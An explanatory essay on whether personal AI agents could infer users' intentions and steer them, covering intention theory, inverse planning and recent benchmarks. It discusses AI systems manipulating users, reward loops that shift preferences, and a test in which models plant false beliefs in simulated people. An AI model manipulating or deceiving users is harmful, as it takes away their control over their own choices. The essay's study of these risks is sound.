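# Could AI systems read people's intentions and use them to take away control over daily life?

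## The worry and the argument behind it

A personal agent is an AI assistant that keeps a memory of its user and can act for them through connected accounts such as email, a calendar or a shop. Google, Meta and OpenAI all released such agents, or similar products, in 2026. To be useful, an agent has to work out what its user wants and plans to do. Some researchers worry that the same knowledge will be used to steer people, a little at a time, until they no longer run their own lives. The worry centres on intentions, meaning settled commitments to do something, because anyone who learns of a plan before it is carried out has a chance to change it.

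An ordinary weekday with a personal agent might go like this. Overnight, the agent reads the user's email, sees that the dentist has moved an appointment, and updates the calendar. At breakfast it texts the user, unprompted, with a menu for Saturday's dinner party and a grocery list without nuts, because the user once mentioned that a guest can't eat them. Around noon it negotiates the monthly bill with the phone company and asks the user before accepting the new price. In the evening the user asks about tyres, and the agent recommends an all-weather set because the photo library has many pictures from long family drives. The user has made perhaps three decisions all day, mostly in response to the agent's proposals.

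### What personal agents do now

Companies already advertise everything in that day. Woodward (2026), who runs Google's AI assistant, Gemini, told the tyre story about his own minivan in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*. Personal Intelligence links Gemini to a person's Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. Gemini used photos of road trips to Oklahoma to suggest tyres, then read the van's number plate from another picture. Google launched the feature in January for paying subscribers in the United States, with it off by default. In Woodward's examples, it mostly looks things up and gives advice.

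Muse, which Meta launched in September for American adults, goes further. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that opens a browser, fills out forms, negotiates, keeps working after the user closes the app and acts on details the user "only mentioned once". Muse asks the user before it sends an email or buys anything, and a separate program called Sentinel has to approve whatever it sends to the internet. Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising, also says that Muse does not share conversations with its advertising systems.

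OpenAI's version is part of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) introduced "dots" on 29 September as always-on agents. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and decides what it may do alone. Since late October a dot can also text its user first. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that on 2 December OpenAI extended dots from its $100-a-month plan to the $20 one, and to Europe. ChatGPT users can separately connect bank accounts, credit scores and health records. A smaller feature for programmers, on by default, guesses the user's next message and lets them accept it with one key.

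These are mostly the companies' own accounts of their products. They are good evidence that the companies aim to sell assistants that work out people's goals, but no evidence of how well the products work. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Simo wrote for OpenAI that the real breakthrough will come when assistants understand a person's goals and pursue them without waiting for a prompt. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about", as quoted in ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026).

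A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, adjusting the numbers to reduce its errors. Then they train it further with rewards. The model produces answers or attempts tasks, people or other programs score the results, and the training adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Only the score determines which behaviour this training reinforces. If it records whether users liked an answer, the model learns to produce answers that users like, which usually, but not always, help them.

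An assistant's memory is usually text stored outside the model. Software selects what looks relevant and passes it to the model with the new request. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved notes, files and connected email among the sources. Users can read a summary of what the assistant remembers, correct it and delete things from it, but they cannot fully audit the memory. OpenAI says the summary may omit details, the sources shown under an answer may not include everything that shaped it, and deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it.

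An agent is a language model connected to tools. The model proposes an action, such as opening a page, then software carries it out and returns the result to the model. This loop repeats until the task is done. ABC News used email to illustrate how an agent differs from a chatbot. A chatbot helps draft a message, whereas an agent can in theory receive a colleague's note, work out what the user might want to say and send the reply. To work out what the user might want to say, the agent has to infer an intention.

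### The argument in five steps

Louis Rosenberg, a virtual-reality pioneer and chief scientist at Unanimous AI, gives one of the fullest statements of the worry. Rosenberg (2026) expects people to wear assistants in glasses and earbuds that track where they are, who they are with and "what you are trying to achieve". He contrasts this with a bicycle, which amplifies the rider's effort, because a worn assistant also talks to the wearer. It can track what the wearer does, say something and adjust to the reaction, and a sponsor could pay to have this feedback loop push the wearer in a chosen direction.

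A worry of this kind depends on five claims, and each of them has its sceptics.

1. AI systems can infer what people intend from what they say and do. Melissa Michelson, a political scientist at Menlo College, objected in Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* that people are not consistent enough to predict reliably and that they muddy their own data, for instance by sharing accounts.
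2. That knowledge can be used against the person it describes. A contributor to a 2026 collection from the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), a research group at Elon University, expects people to grow wise to AI systems, as children in time learn to tell commercials from programmes.
3. Someone, or something, has a reason to use it that way. Robert Atkinson, who heads a technology policy think tank, told Pew Research Center that a company whose system does not improve people's lives will be unable to sell it.
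4. The effects amount to lost control over daily life. Chris Labash of Carnegie Mellon University replied in the same canvassing that people will hand over many decisions willingly and still decide which ones to hand over.
5. Nothing corrects this in time. Marc Rotenberg, who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, predicted that new laws would set high standards for human oversight and that systems failing them would be shut down.

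The list is a reconstruction, and no single author defends all five steps. Rosenberg comes closest, but he clearly thinks the last step is avoidable, since he calls for rules. He would ban agents from talking users into anything they had not asked for help with, and he would prefer to outlaw conversational advertising altogether. Writers on "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose influence through many small handovers to AI, rely mostly on the last two steps and much less on the first.

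None of the replies settles the step it answers. Google concedes part of Michelson's point. Woodward warns that Gemini may infer from hundreds of photos taken at a golf course that the user loves golf, when the user actually loves a son who plays. But the user can correct that guess in a sentence, and each correction gives the assistant more information. Atkinson's reply works only if customers can tell when a product has stopped serving them, which anyone who accepts step two would doubt. Rotenberg was still arguing for prohibitions by early 2026, on the ground that some harms are irreversible once entrenched and that the people affected often have no realistic way to resist.

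### Who or what does the steering

The "someone, or something" in step three covers three different worries. People often run them together, though they call for different evidence.

The least technically demanding version of the worry is that a company uses AI to steer its users. The company needs only a business reason and a way to act on it, and the AI needs no will of its own. Christopher Savage, a lawyer who works on regulation, told Pew Research Center that most AI systems would probably come from organisations with "an interest in steering people's decisions in particular ways". In Pew Research Center's *Expert essays on human agency and digital life*, the forecaster Paul Saffo argued that however clever AI systems become, they will take orders from a boss who is not the user. He gave the example of ride-hailing apps, whose algorithms he said calculate how far a fare can rise before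 the customer walks away. The researchers Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn use the term "intention economy" for a market that collects, trades and steers signals of what people intend. Meta's promise to keep Muse away from its ad systems is evidence against this version of the worry for as long as Meta keeps the promise.

People could also lose control without anyone intending it. A system rewarded for pleasing its user might offer more of what the user liked before, then use their choices to decide what to offer next. Over the years, this loop may leave the person wanting less than they once did. Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future described a similar problem in Pew Research Center's essay collection. In his scenario, people choose freely from a menu, but some options are missing because they looked obviously wrong, would not translate into code, or never reached the system. Cascio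 thought the damage could stay minor as long as people can still choose things that aren't on the menu. Gary Grossman, in the same collection, feared that the loop "turns us into people we did not consciously intend to be". Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew have argued that even AI systems built to follow human intentions could wear down people's agency. Better behaviour by companies would not be enough to prevent this, because it could happen even when their intentions are good.

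Last, an AI system might manipulate people to advance its own aims, which neither its user nor its maker chose. Few of the experts in these collections argue for this. The writer Maggie Jackson comes closest when she mentions "increasingly powerful intelligences other than our own", but she names human weakness as the cause. Saffo rules the possibility out because he holds that AI systems "will never be truly autonomous". The programmer Seth Finkelstein, in the Imagining the Digital Future Center report, calls predictions of AI doom "complete blithering nonsense" and complains that their defenders treat the lack of a disproof as a reason to worry. People who argue for this version of the worry have the most to prove. They have to show that an AI system can hold an aim nobody gave it, and hold it steadily enough to manipulate people over time.

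Rosenberg thinks a user may be unable to tell whether they, the agent or the company behind it is in control, and that all three may share control.

### How experts have split

In the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, Pew Research Center and Elon University asked experts the general question of whether, by 2035, the design of AI systems would let humans "easily be in control of most tech-aided decision-making" relevant to their lives. In the results, published in 2023, 56% of the 540 respondents said no and 44% said yes. Pew called the survey nonscientific because the respondents were not a random sample. It also described the 44% as people who "hope or expect" that humans will be in control, so some of them may have been stating a wish. And because the question was about design, a respondent could say no with clumsy software in mind, without fearing manipulation.

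Elon's centre ran a follow-up between December 2025 and February 2026, this time without Pew. Anderson and Rainie (2026), in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, report that 386 experts took part, fewer than one in ten of those invited, again with no random sampling. About 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key social systems within ten years. More than half (56%) expected AI at that stage to "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions. About half thought people would then be somewhat to very resilient, while 45% thought they would be only a little resilient or not at all. The experts divided almost evenly over whether people would be more satisfied with AI systems by then, more dissatisfied, or equally both.

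The two studies asked different questions, so it is a coincidence that both found 56%. The newer figure also covers many kinds of influence on decisions, including some as harmless as a weather forecast. The experts' fears are clearer in their written answers, where loss of human agency was the greatest concern, ahead of jobs and the loss of a shared reality, though the policy analyst Adam Thierer looked forward to humanity's "finest moment". About a quarter of the essayists who answered a question about language models had used one for at least some of the writing. Many of the essayists predicted that most people will accept AI's influence and feel no need to resist it. If they are right, step five becomes harder to dismiss, because laws and markets both tend to change only after someone complains.

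## What an intention is and how it can be inferred

Someone who decides on Monday to see a film on Friday has formed an intention, and it already affects her week. She turns down a dinner invitation for Friday, checks which cinemas are near work and stops wondering what to do that evening. The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of intention on effects like these, first in papers from the early 1980s and then in the book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, calls it the most influential account of intentions for the future.

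### Intentions as plans

Bratman (1987) describes an intention as a commitment to act. When the time comes, it controls what the person does, unless something interferes. Until then it "resists reconsideration", so the person normally treats the decision as settled. It also leads to further intentions, because someone who intends to see a film has to settle when to leave work and how to get there. But if the cinema cancels the screening, or they come to want something else, they have good reason to reconsider.

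People need such commitments because they have limited time to think and others rely on what they say they will do. Their plans are usually partial. Someone who intends to visit Japan next month can choose a hotel later, but will probably fix the dates before buying a ticket. *Rational Planning Agency* (Bratman, 2017) describes how partial plans pose problems about means and rule out some of the possible solutions. So anyone who learns of a partial plan learns what the person will soon be looking for and which decisions are still open. A personal agent that proposes a menu for its user's dinner party is filling in a missing part of the user's plan.

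Intentions can also lapse. Makowski points out that people in changeable surroundings often abandon an intention without reconsidering it, a case Bratman deliberately left aside. An observer who correctly identified someone's plan on Monday may therefore be wrong by Thursday, even though the person made no new decision. Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to build machines that plan. Cohen and Levesque (1990) turned Bratman's account into formal logic in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, and much of their work went into stating when an artificial agent may drop a goal.

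### Desire, preference, habit and prediction

A person can strongly want to do something without being committed to doing it. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, describes wanting to play basketball today and also wanting to finish a paper today, while knowing there is time for only one. He can rationally have both desires, but it would be irrational to intend both, because they can't fit into a single plan that he believes he can carry out. An observer who learns that Bratman wants to play basketball therefore learns little about the paper, but one who learns that he intends to play can infer that he probably doesn't intend to finish the paper today.

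A preference only ranks options. Someone can prefer Thai food to pizza for years without planning to eat either tonight. People can also form an intention where they have no preference. If two screenings look equally good, a filmgoer can pick the earlier one and then arrange her evening around it.

Habits produce behaviour that looks planned. A driver heading for the supermarket on a Saturday takes the turning for the office, because that is the route she drives every weekday. An observer who assumes that every act is planned would conclude that she intends to go to work. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) cites evidence that the brain has one system that plans ahead using a model of the world and another that works without one.

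An intention also differs from a prediction about oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives Bratman's example of a man who intends to post his bills on the way to work but doesn't believe he will, because he knows he is forgetful. Conversely, someone can expect to trip over a step without intending to. Some philosophers, including David Velleman, hold that intending to do something includes believing that one will do it. They can reply that the forgetful man only intends to try. Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished intentions from predictions by the kind of mistake involved. If the man walks past the postbox, his mistake is in what he did, whereas a false prediction is a mistake of judgement.

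Researchers who work on language models usually mean something looser by "intent". *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) uses the word to mean the aim behind a request, such as wanting to know the capital of France. The paper counts a model as understanding intent if it gives the same spread of answers to different wordings of one request and a different spread to requests with different aims. This is a reasonable test of whether a model responds to the aim rather than the wording, but a model could pass it without being able to tell whether someone asking about trains to Paris has decided to go.

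### Half-formed intentions

Sometimes people haven't yet decided what they want. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft feels wrong, so the user asks for "a unique tone". The chatbot asks what kind of tone, but the user can't say because they haven't decided yet. A very emotional draft is too much, and a toned-down one is too distant. Only after several more attempts does the user realise that the essay should be revealing but restrained.

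Everyday plans are often unsettled. A person may ask two friends whether they are free on Friday, then decide whom to visit once one replies. Some philosophers call such cases partial intentions, by analogy with beliefs held with less than full confidence. On that view, an observer could correctly say that the person half intends to visit a particular friend. But if the person has settled nothing, an observer can at most identify the range of things they might come to want.

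This limits the first step of the argument about steering, that AI systems can infer what people intend. The intentions of people without a settled plan are hard to infer, but these people are presumably also easier to influence than those who have made up their minds.

### Reasoning backwards from act to aim

When a person has an intention, an observer has to infer it from its effects. Baker and colleagues open with the example of a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns and runs back the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. People come up with such explanations effortlessly, and six-month-old babies already treat simple human movements as directed at a goal. But the evidence always fits more than one explanation, so observers also need a lot of prior knowledge about what people tend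 to want.

Baker and colleagues call their account inverse planning. Ordinary planning starts with a goal and works out which actions would reach it. Inverse planning starts with the actions, asks how likely each possible goal would have made them, and weighs the answer by how common each goal is to begin with. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the two:

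P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right, the likelihood, comes from a model of planning in which every step takes a little effort, so people usually take efficient routes. The second term, the prior, is how probable the goal was before anyone saw the actions.

To test this, the researchers showed people animated shapes moving through simple mazes. Some participants judged where a shape was heading while it moved, and others judged where it had been heading at an earlier point or predicted its next moves. The researchers then compared several versions of the model, including one in which goals could change along the way and one in which a shape could have a subgoal. Approximately rational inference of this kind accounted for people's judgements. This is good evidence about how observers think, but it can't show how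 often they are right about real people, since the shapes had no minds. The model also assumed that each shape knew the whole maze, whereas real people sometimes act on false beliefs, as when someone walks to a shop without knowing it has closed.

Computer scientists developed a related method, inverse reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a score for each thing that could happen, and looks for the behaviour that scores highest overall. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) started from behaviour they assumed was optimal and looked for the reward function behind it. They found that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. For example, if every outcome scores zero, anything a person does is optimal. To narrow the choice, they preferred reward functions under which the observed behaviour outscores the alternatives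 by as much as possible.

A reward function is closer to a set of preferences than to an intention. It can record that someone prefers films to quiet evenings, but not that she decided on Monday to see a film and has since stopped thinking about it.

### A search for film times

In this example, all the numbers are invented. It is five o'clock on a Friday, and an assistant's records show that its user goes home on 70% of Fridays, to the cinema on 20% and to a friend's on 10%. The user then searches for film times. The likelihood of that search is 0.6 if the user is going to the cinema, 0.1 if visiting a friend and 0.02 if going home. Multiplying each destination's prior probability by the likelihood of the search gives 0.014 for home, 0.12 for the cinema and 0.01 for the friend's. Dividing each product by their total, 0.144, turns them back into probabilities. The probability that the user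 is going to the cinema is therefore 0.12 / 0.144, or about 0.83.

Ten minutes later the user orders a takeaway for delivery to their home at eight. Suppose the chance of such an order is 0.3 for someone going home and 0.02 for someone with either of the other plans. Repeating the calculation with the new probabilities lowers the probability of the cinema to 0.35 and makes home the best guess again.

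| Plan | Before any clue | Likelihood of the search | After the search | Likelihood of the takeaway order | After the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going home | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Cinema | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Visiting a friend | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The prior matters as much as the clue. If a user went to the cinema on only one Friday in fifty, to a friend's on one in ten, and home on the rest, the same search would raise the probability of the cinema to only about 0.30. A long memory of a person's past therefore helps an assistant infer their intentions, even when most of it seems trivial.

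The calculation also depends on choices that don't come from the data. Somebody had to write the list of plans, and a plan missing from the list can't be inferred, however strong the evidence. If the user was looking up film times for a daughter and that plan isn't listed, the assistant will assign a high probability to a wrong one. Similarly, Google's Gemini might wrongly infer from a parent's photos at a golf course that the parent loves golf. Multiplying the probabilities of the clues also assumes that, for a given plan, the clues are independent.

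### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Suppose a user searches for film times every Friday but never goes. After a few months, an assistant will predict this reliably. The search is now equally likely whatever the user does next, so it no longer changes the assistant's probabilities, and the prior probability of a cinema trip is close to zero. But the assistant still can't tell whether the user wants to go and keeps putting it off, or just enjoys reading about films on the bus home. An offer to book a seat might help in the first case but would be a nuisance in the second.

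Observing more of a person's behaviour would not settle what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats behaviour as the joint product of a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, and any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and simply produce the behaviour.

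The usual way to solve such a problem is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could generate it, and showed that for any reasonable programming language, some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. Another is that they want exactly what they do at every moment and never make a mistake. A third is that they want the exact opposite and always choose the worst option, which would mean that the person browsing films hates browsing but always fails to avoid it.

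They also showed that reversing both the wants and the planner in a sensible explanation gives another explanation that is about as simple and predicts the same behaviour. They argued, but could not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones because it has to include a great deal of detail about human error. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want would have to separate their taste for chocolate from effects like this.

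Armstrong and Mindermann draw on an earlier theorem to note that, without assumptions about how a person errs, no course of action is safe for someone trying to help them. Whatever the helper does, the person could have wants for which the resulting loss is at least half the worst possible.

Procrastination shows why it is hard to infer what people want from what they do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining is worth −1 point, exercising −16 and the benefits afterwards 30. The person counts anything one step away at half its value and anything two steps away at a third. At home, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 8 + 10, or 1 point, which beats doing nothing. Once the person has joined, exercise is immediate and the benefits are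 one step away, so the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 15, or −1, and the person goes home. Experiments suggest that people do discount the future roughly like this, and Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour alone generally contains too little information to work out what would be best for someone who does. Measurement also cannot determine whether the person's real preference is the one they had before joining or the one they had at the gym door.

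### What assumptions and questions can add

People explain one another's behaviour all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and which choices count as mistakes. They call these normative assumptions, and they see "no reason for despair", since a few good ones might be enough to learn the rest from data. Owain Evans and colleagues, whose work they discuss, built specific biases such as short-sighted planning into their model and inferred a person's biases and preferences together. A language model trained on human writing has probably absorbed many of the same assumptions, because people write so much about why others do things.

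Watching someone in varied circumstances also helps, provided the observer already knows roughly how that person errs. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that if people's choices are random in one particular way, their behaviour in sufficiently different environments resolves the ambiguity that Ng and Russell had found. An assistant could try something similar with the film browser. If a friend turns up with a spare ticket and the user goes gladly, procrastination becomes the better explanation. But if the assistant knows nothing about how the user errs, Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, since the user may have gone out of politeness. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) describe the true relation between human preferences and behaviour as "very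 complex", so any model of human error simple enough to use will be wrong somewhere.

The obvious way to learn someone's intention is to ask them. Most friends would accept "I keep meaning to go" as an answer, and an assistant that talks to its user can easily ask. Asking is the best reply to the theoretical limit, and it probably resolves most everyday cases. But an answer is only as reliable as the person's self-knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change how people report their own values. In another study, some participants changed their view of which choice was rational after the experimenters argued for one side. The person who browses film listings might say "I keep meaning to go" because it sounds better than "I like reading listings".

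The remaining difficulty mostly affects someone who wants to help, because they need to know whether the user would be glad to have gone to the cinema. A cinema chain that wants to sell seats only needs to know which message to send, and when, to get people to come, and it can learn that from behaviour alone.

### Reading, predicting and causing

Reading an intention, predicting an act and causing an intention are easy to confuse. A system reads an intention when it correctly identifies a commitment the person already has. It predicts an act when it is right about what the person will do. The person need not have an intention for this, as when a driver turns towards the office out of habit. The system causes an intention when the person forms a commitment because of something the system did.

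At five on a Friday, an agent messages its user, offering to book two seats for a film that evening, and she says yes. She may have decided on Monday to go, in which case the agent inferred her plan. She may have had no plan but been likely to go anyway, in which case it made a good prediction. Or she may have been on her way home and only thought of seeing a film because of the message. The company's records would show the same suggestion and booking in all three cases. A system that causes what it predicts will therefore appear to infer intentions accurately, so accuracy figures for current systems mean little unless the test rules this out.

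Armstrong and Mindermann describe a simple version of the error, in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. They define overriding a person's wants as putting that person in a situation where their behaviour serves those wants badly. The definition is sensible, but applying it requires knowing what the person wanted, which behaviour doesn't reveal. The same error can drive the loop of offers and choices that leads to preference shift, in which the system changes what a person wants.

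When an intention is only half formed, it may be impossible even in principle to separate inferring it from causing it. Kim and colleagues trained their models on simulated users, each with a hidden tree of increasingly specific wishes, such as "an animal", "a pet" and "a cat". The model earned a point for every wish it uncovered, by asking about it or showing an example, and lost up to a point for long-winded replies. Because the tree was fixed in advance, the model could not create new wishes. Real people have no such tree, and the researchers acknowledge that users may form their intentions entirely during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting. In a trial with 75 people, users were more satisfied with the trained model and finished sooner. Some said it seemed to "anticipate" what they wanted, though they might well have said the same if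 the model had given them the idea.

For ordinary plans, an experiment can separate prediction from causation. The company running the agent withholds the suggestion on randomly chosen Fridays and compares how often the user goes to the cinema with and without it. Suppose the user goes on six Fridays in ten when the suggestion arrives and on two in ten when it doesn't. An agent that sends the suggestion and predicts a cinema trip will be right 60% of the time, but it will have caused about two-thirds of the trips it correctly predicted. Companies can run this experiment easily and have a commercial reason to, since it shows which suggestions work. Users can run only a rough version, by turning the suggestions off for a few weeks and seeing what they do.

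## How well current AI infers aims and predicts choices

Researchers can test a system on records of past behaviour, or on answers that people give separately, so that it can't cause what it predicts. Most of the recent evidence about real people comes from tests like these, and the results vary a lot by task. The best models are better than ordinary people at tracking who believes what in an invented scene, but some predictions about real individuals are hardly better than a sensible guess.

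### Beliefs and moves in artificial settings

Mental-state inference means working out what someone believes, wants or intends from what they say and do. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind and often test it with a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is out. Children pass if they say Sally will look in the basket, because that answer requires thinking about what Sally believes. Language models have done well on such stories for several years, so some researchers now use tests in which a model has to act on what it infers.

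Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, asked models to plant beliefs. The model controls a small world of rooms, people and objects, and it receives a goal, such as making Olivia believe that the laptop is in the break room when it is really in reception. The model can't talk to Olivia, so it has to bring her and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria and only then move the laptop to reception. Harder tasks involve what one person believes about another person's beliefs, or combine up to three goals. The 600 tasks take place in settings such as a hospital, a military base and a wedding reception.

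GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, succeeded in about 80% of the tasks that involved a false belief. Forty people who used a drag-and-drop version succeeded in about 55%. The other five models did worse than the people, although for the best of them, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (48%), the gap was not statistically significant. Both people and models succeeded more often at planting true beliefs than false ones.

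GPT-5's results depended more on the setting than people's did, even though the underlying problems were the same. Over all the tasks, its success rate in a given setting typically differed from its average by about five percentage points, compared with about one point for people. The human group was also not especially hard to beat, since Slater and colleagues recruited its members online, paid them about £9 an hour and gave them one attempt at each task. The characters were much simpler than real people. They went wherever the model sent them, saw everything in their room and never guessed at anything they hadn't seen. The tasks covered only beliefs, so GPT-5's score is no evidence that it can tell what someone wants or intends.

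Strategic games come closer to testing whether AI can read intentions, because a player has to anticipate the opponent's next move. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,099 runs of language models with 251 people in two such games. In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to what the employee seemed to expect, so employees did well only if they anticipated how it would react to their earlier choices. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 earned about as much as people did and worked about as often, in 34% of rounds. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and one from DeepSeek, shirked at least 95% of the time and earned much less. But GPT-4.1 reached the human level when it was prompted to predict the employer's move in every round.

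The second game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs. The simplest did not reason about the other player, while the most sophisticated reasoned about what the other player expected it to do. GPT-5 beat the human average against all three. Its results improved against more sophisticated opponents, while people's got slightly worse. The researchers estimated that GPT-5 usually reasoned one step ahead of its opponent, whereas people did so reliably only against the simplest program.

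The conditions favoured GPT-5. People had at most three seconds for each move in rock-paper-scissors, while GPT-5 received a written history of the game with every prompt. The opponents also followed fixed rules, which made them easier to work out than a person who gets bored, tired or annoyed.

### Do the tests reward shortcuts?

Some critics doubt that high scores on these tests show that models infer mental states. Models' training text contains many versions of the Sally and Anne story, along with the right answer. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to the test stories could make a leading model fail. When the container was transparent, for instance, the model still answered as though the character couldn't see what was in it.

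Slater and colleagues turned every task into questions about a story in which the same beliefs arise. In 74 of the 440 false-belief tasks, GPT-5 planted the belief but got at least one of the matching questions wrong. This supports the critics, because a person who knows how to mislead Olivia about the laptop can presumably also say where she thinks it is. The researchers accept that GPT-5 may have used shortcuts.

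Sohail and colleagues found some contrary evidence when they fitted several mathematical accounts of learning to each player's choices in the inspection game. In the account that best fitted both GPT-5 and people, players consider how their own choices will influence the opponent. It fitted better than a simpler account in which players just repeat whatever has worked before. But it did not reproduce how often GPT-5 switched between working and shirking, so it is at best an approximation.

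The risk of steering depends more on whether a model's method still works when the situation changes than on whether the model really understands people. A shortcut that works on most people most of the time would be enough for a company that wants to influence them. The differences between settings in the belief-planting tasks are therefore more worrying for anyone who relies on the model than the question of whether it really understands people.

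All the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, and results on later ones are scarce. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, and 13 smaller or older ones on a game designed for the study that is hard to solve from memory. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they must pick the same word without communicating. One word suits the first player's profession, one suits the second's, one loosely suits both, and one is a common word unrelated to either.

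The best choice depends on what each player knows. If each knows the other's profession, both should pick the word that suits both professions. If only the first player knows both professions, that player should pick the word that suits the second, who knows only their own. If neither knows the other's profession, both should pick the unrelated word. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked correctly almost every time in the first two situations, but did poorly in the third unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Most of the other models made the expected match only 20% to 30% of the time in the second situation, often because they treated one player's private knowledge as shared.

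The researchers work at Google, and most of the models they tested were Google's. The game also had no human players, and a model may coordinate more easily with its own copy than with a stranger. Still, the weakness they found is relevant to personal agents, because an agent that forgets what its user doesn't know will misread why the user is doing something.

### What a phone user does next

Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, used screenshots covering about 1,800 hours of phone use by 20 people over four weeks in spring 2021. One AI model turned the screenshots into short descriptions of actions, each covering an average of about 15 seconds. The researchers then trained another model, LongNAP, to read 16 actions and predict the next eight.

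LongNAP first writes down a guess about what the person is doing and uses it to search its notes on that person's earlier behaviour. It then uses those notes to revise the guess and predict what the person will do next. In the researchers' example, someone has just received critical reviews of a paper. The notes record that this person procrastinates, prefers the messaging app Slack and tends to share out work, so LongNAP predicts that they will check their experiments and then message their co-authors. During training, LongNAP earned a higher reward the more closely its prediction matched what the person did next. The researchers trained a separate copy for each of the 20 people on the first two weeks of data and ran the final test on the fourth week.

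Another AI model scored each prediction from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more counted as well aligned, which roughly means that the main activity was right but some details were wrong. Overall, 17.1% of the predictions were well aligned, compared with 25.9% of those in which LongNAP was most confident. When it could make 20 attempts, at least one was well aligned 36.3% of the time.

These figures are low for a forecast covering only about two minutes of phone use, but the model had to predict a sequence of specific actions out of thousands of possibilities. Training on the person's past behaviour clearly helped. LongNAP's average score was 0.38, compared with 0.27 for a version of Gemini that was given examples of that behaviour but not trained on it. All the comparisons were with other language models, so they don't show how well a simple rule would do, such as predicting that people will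 carry on with what they are already doing.

Some people were much easier to predict than others. Average scores per person ranged from 0.30 to 0.46, and one of the two most predictable people used their phone almost entirely to fill in online surveys. When the researchers trained a single model on ten people and tested it on five new ones, it did only 13% better than Gemini. Most of LongNAP's advantage therefore came from studying a particular person for weeks, which a personal agent with a long memory can also do.

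Predicting actions doesn't require knowing the intentions behind them. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used a more direct record of intentions because the participants wrote them down. A phone manufacturer recorded 90 volunteers in spring 2024. Whenever they switched apps, a box appeared for them to enter what they wanted to do. A typical answer might be to order a latte without ice through a delivery app.

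The full dataset contains 72,511 intentions, but only 13,149 came from these volunteers. Language models generated the rest, which student judges found somewhat less realistic. The researchers used both kinds for training but only the volunteers' intentions for testing, so the artificial data did not make the test easier.

The systems had to predict a user's next intention from the previous 50, the time and a profile of the user. The best one identified the right category 54.2% of the time, out of about 120 categories such as shopping or messaging tasks. Random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time, but people return to the same few apps so often that guessing each person's most common category would probably do much better. The systems were worse at predicting the details. On a scale where 1 means that the predicted and actual descriptions have the same meaning, the best average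 was 0.42. The highest-scoring models were small ones with extra training on this dataset. Commercial models without that training got the category right between 15.5% and 48.5% of the time, but they included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which are now old.

A personal agent would also have to infer the earlier intentions and then carry out the one it predicts. When Yan and colleagues tested this whole process, the best combination completed the user's next task 22.7% of the time. When they told the system what the user intended, it completed 47.6%. Perfect inference would therefore roughly double the success rate but still leave more than half of the tasks unfinished, because the agent often failed to operate the phone correctly.

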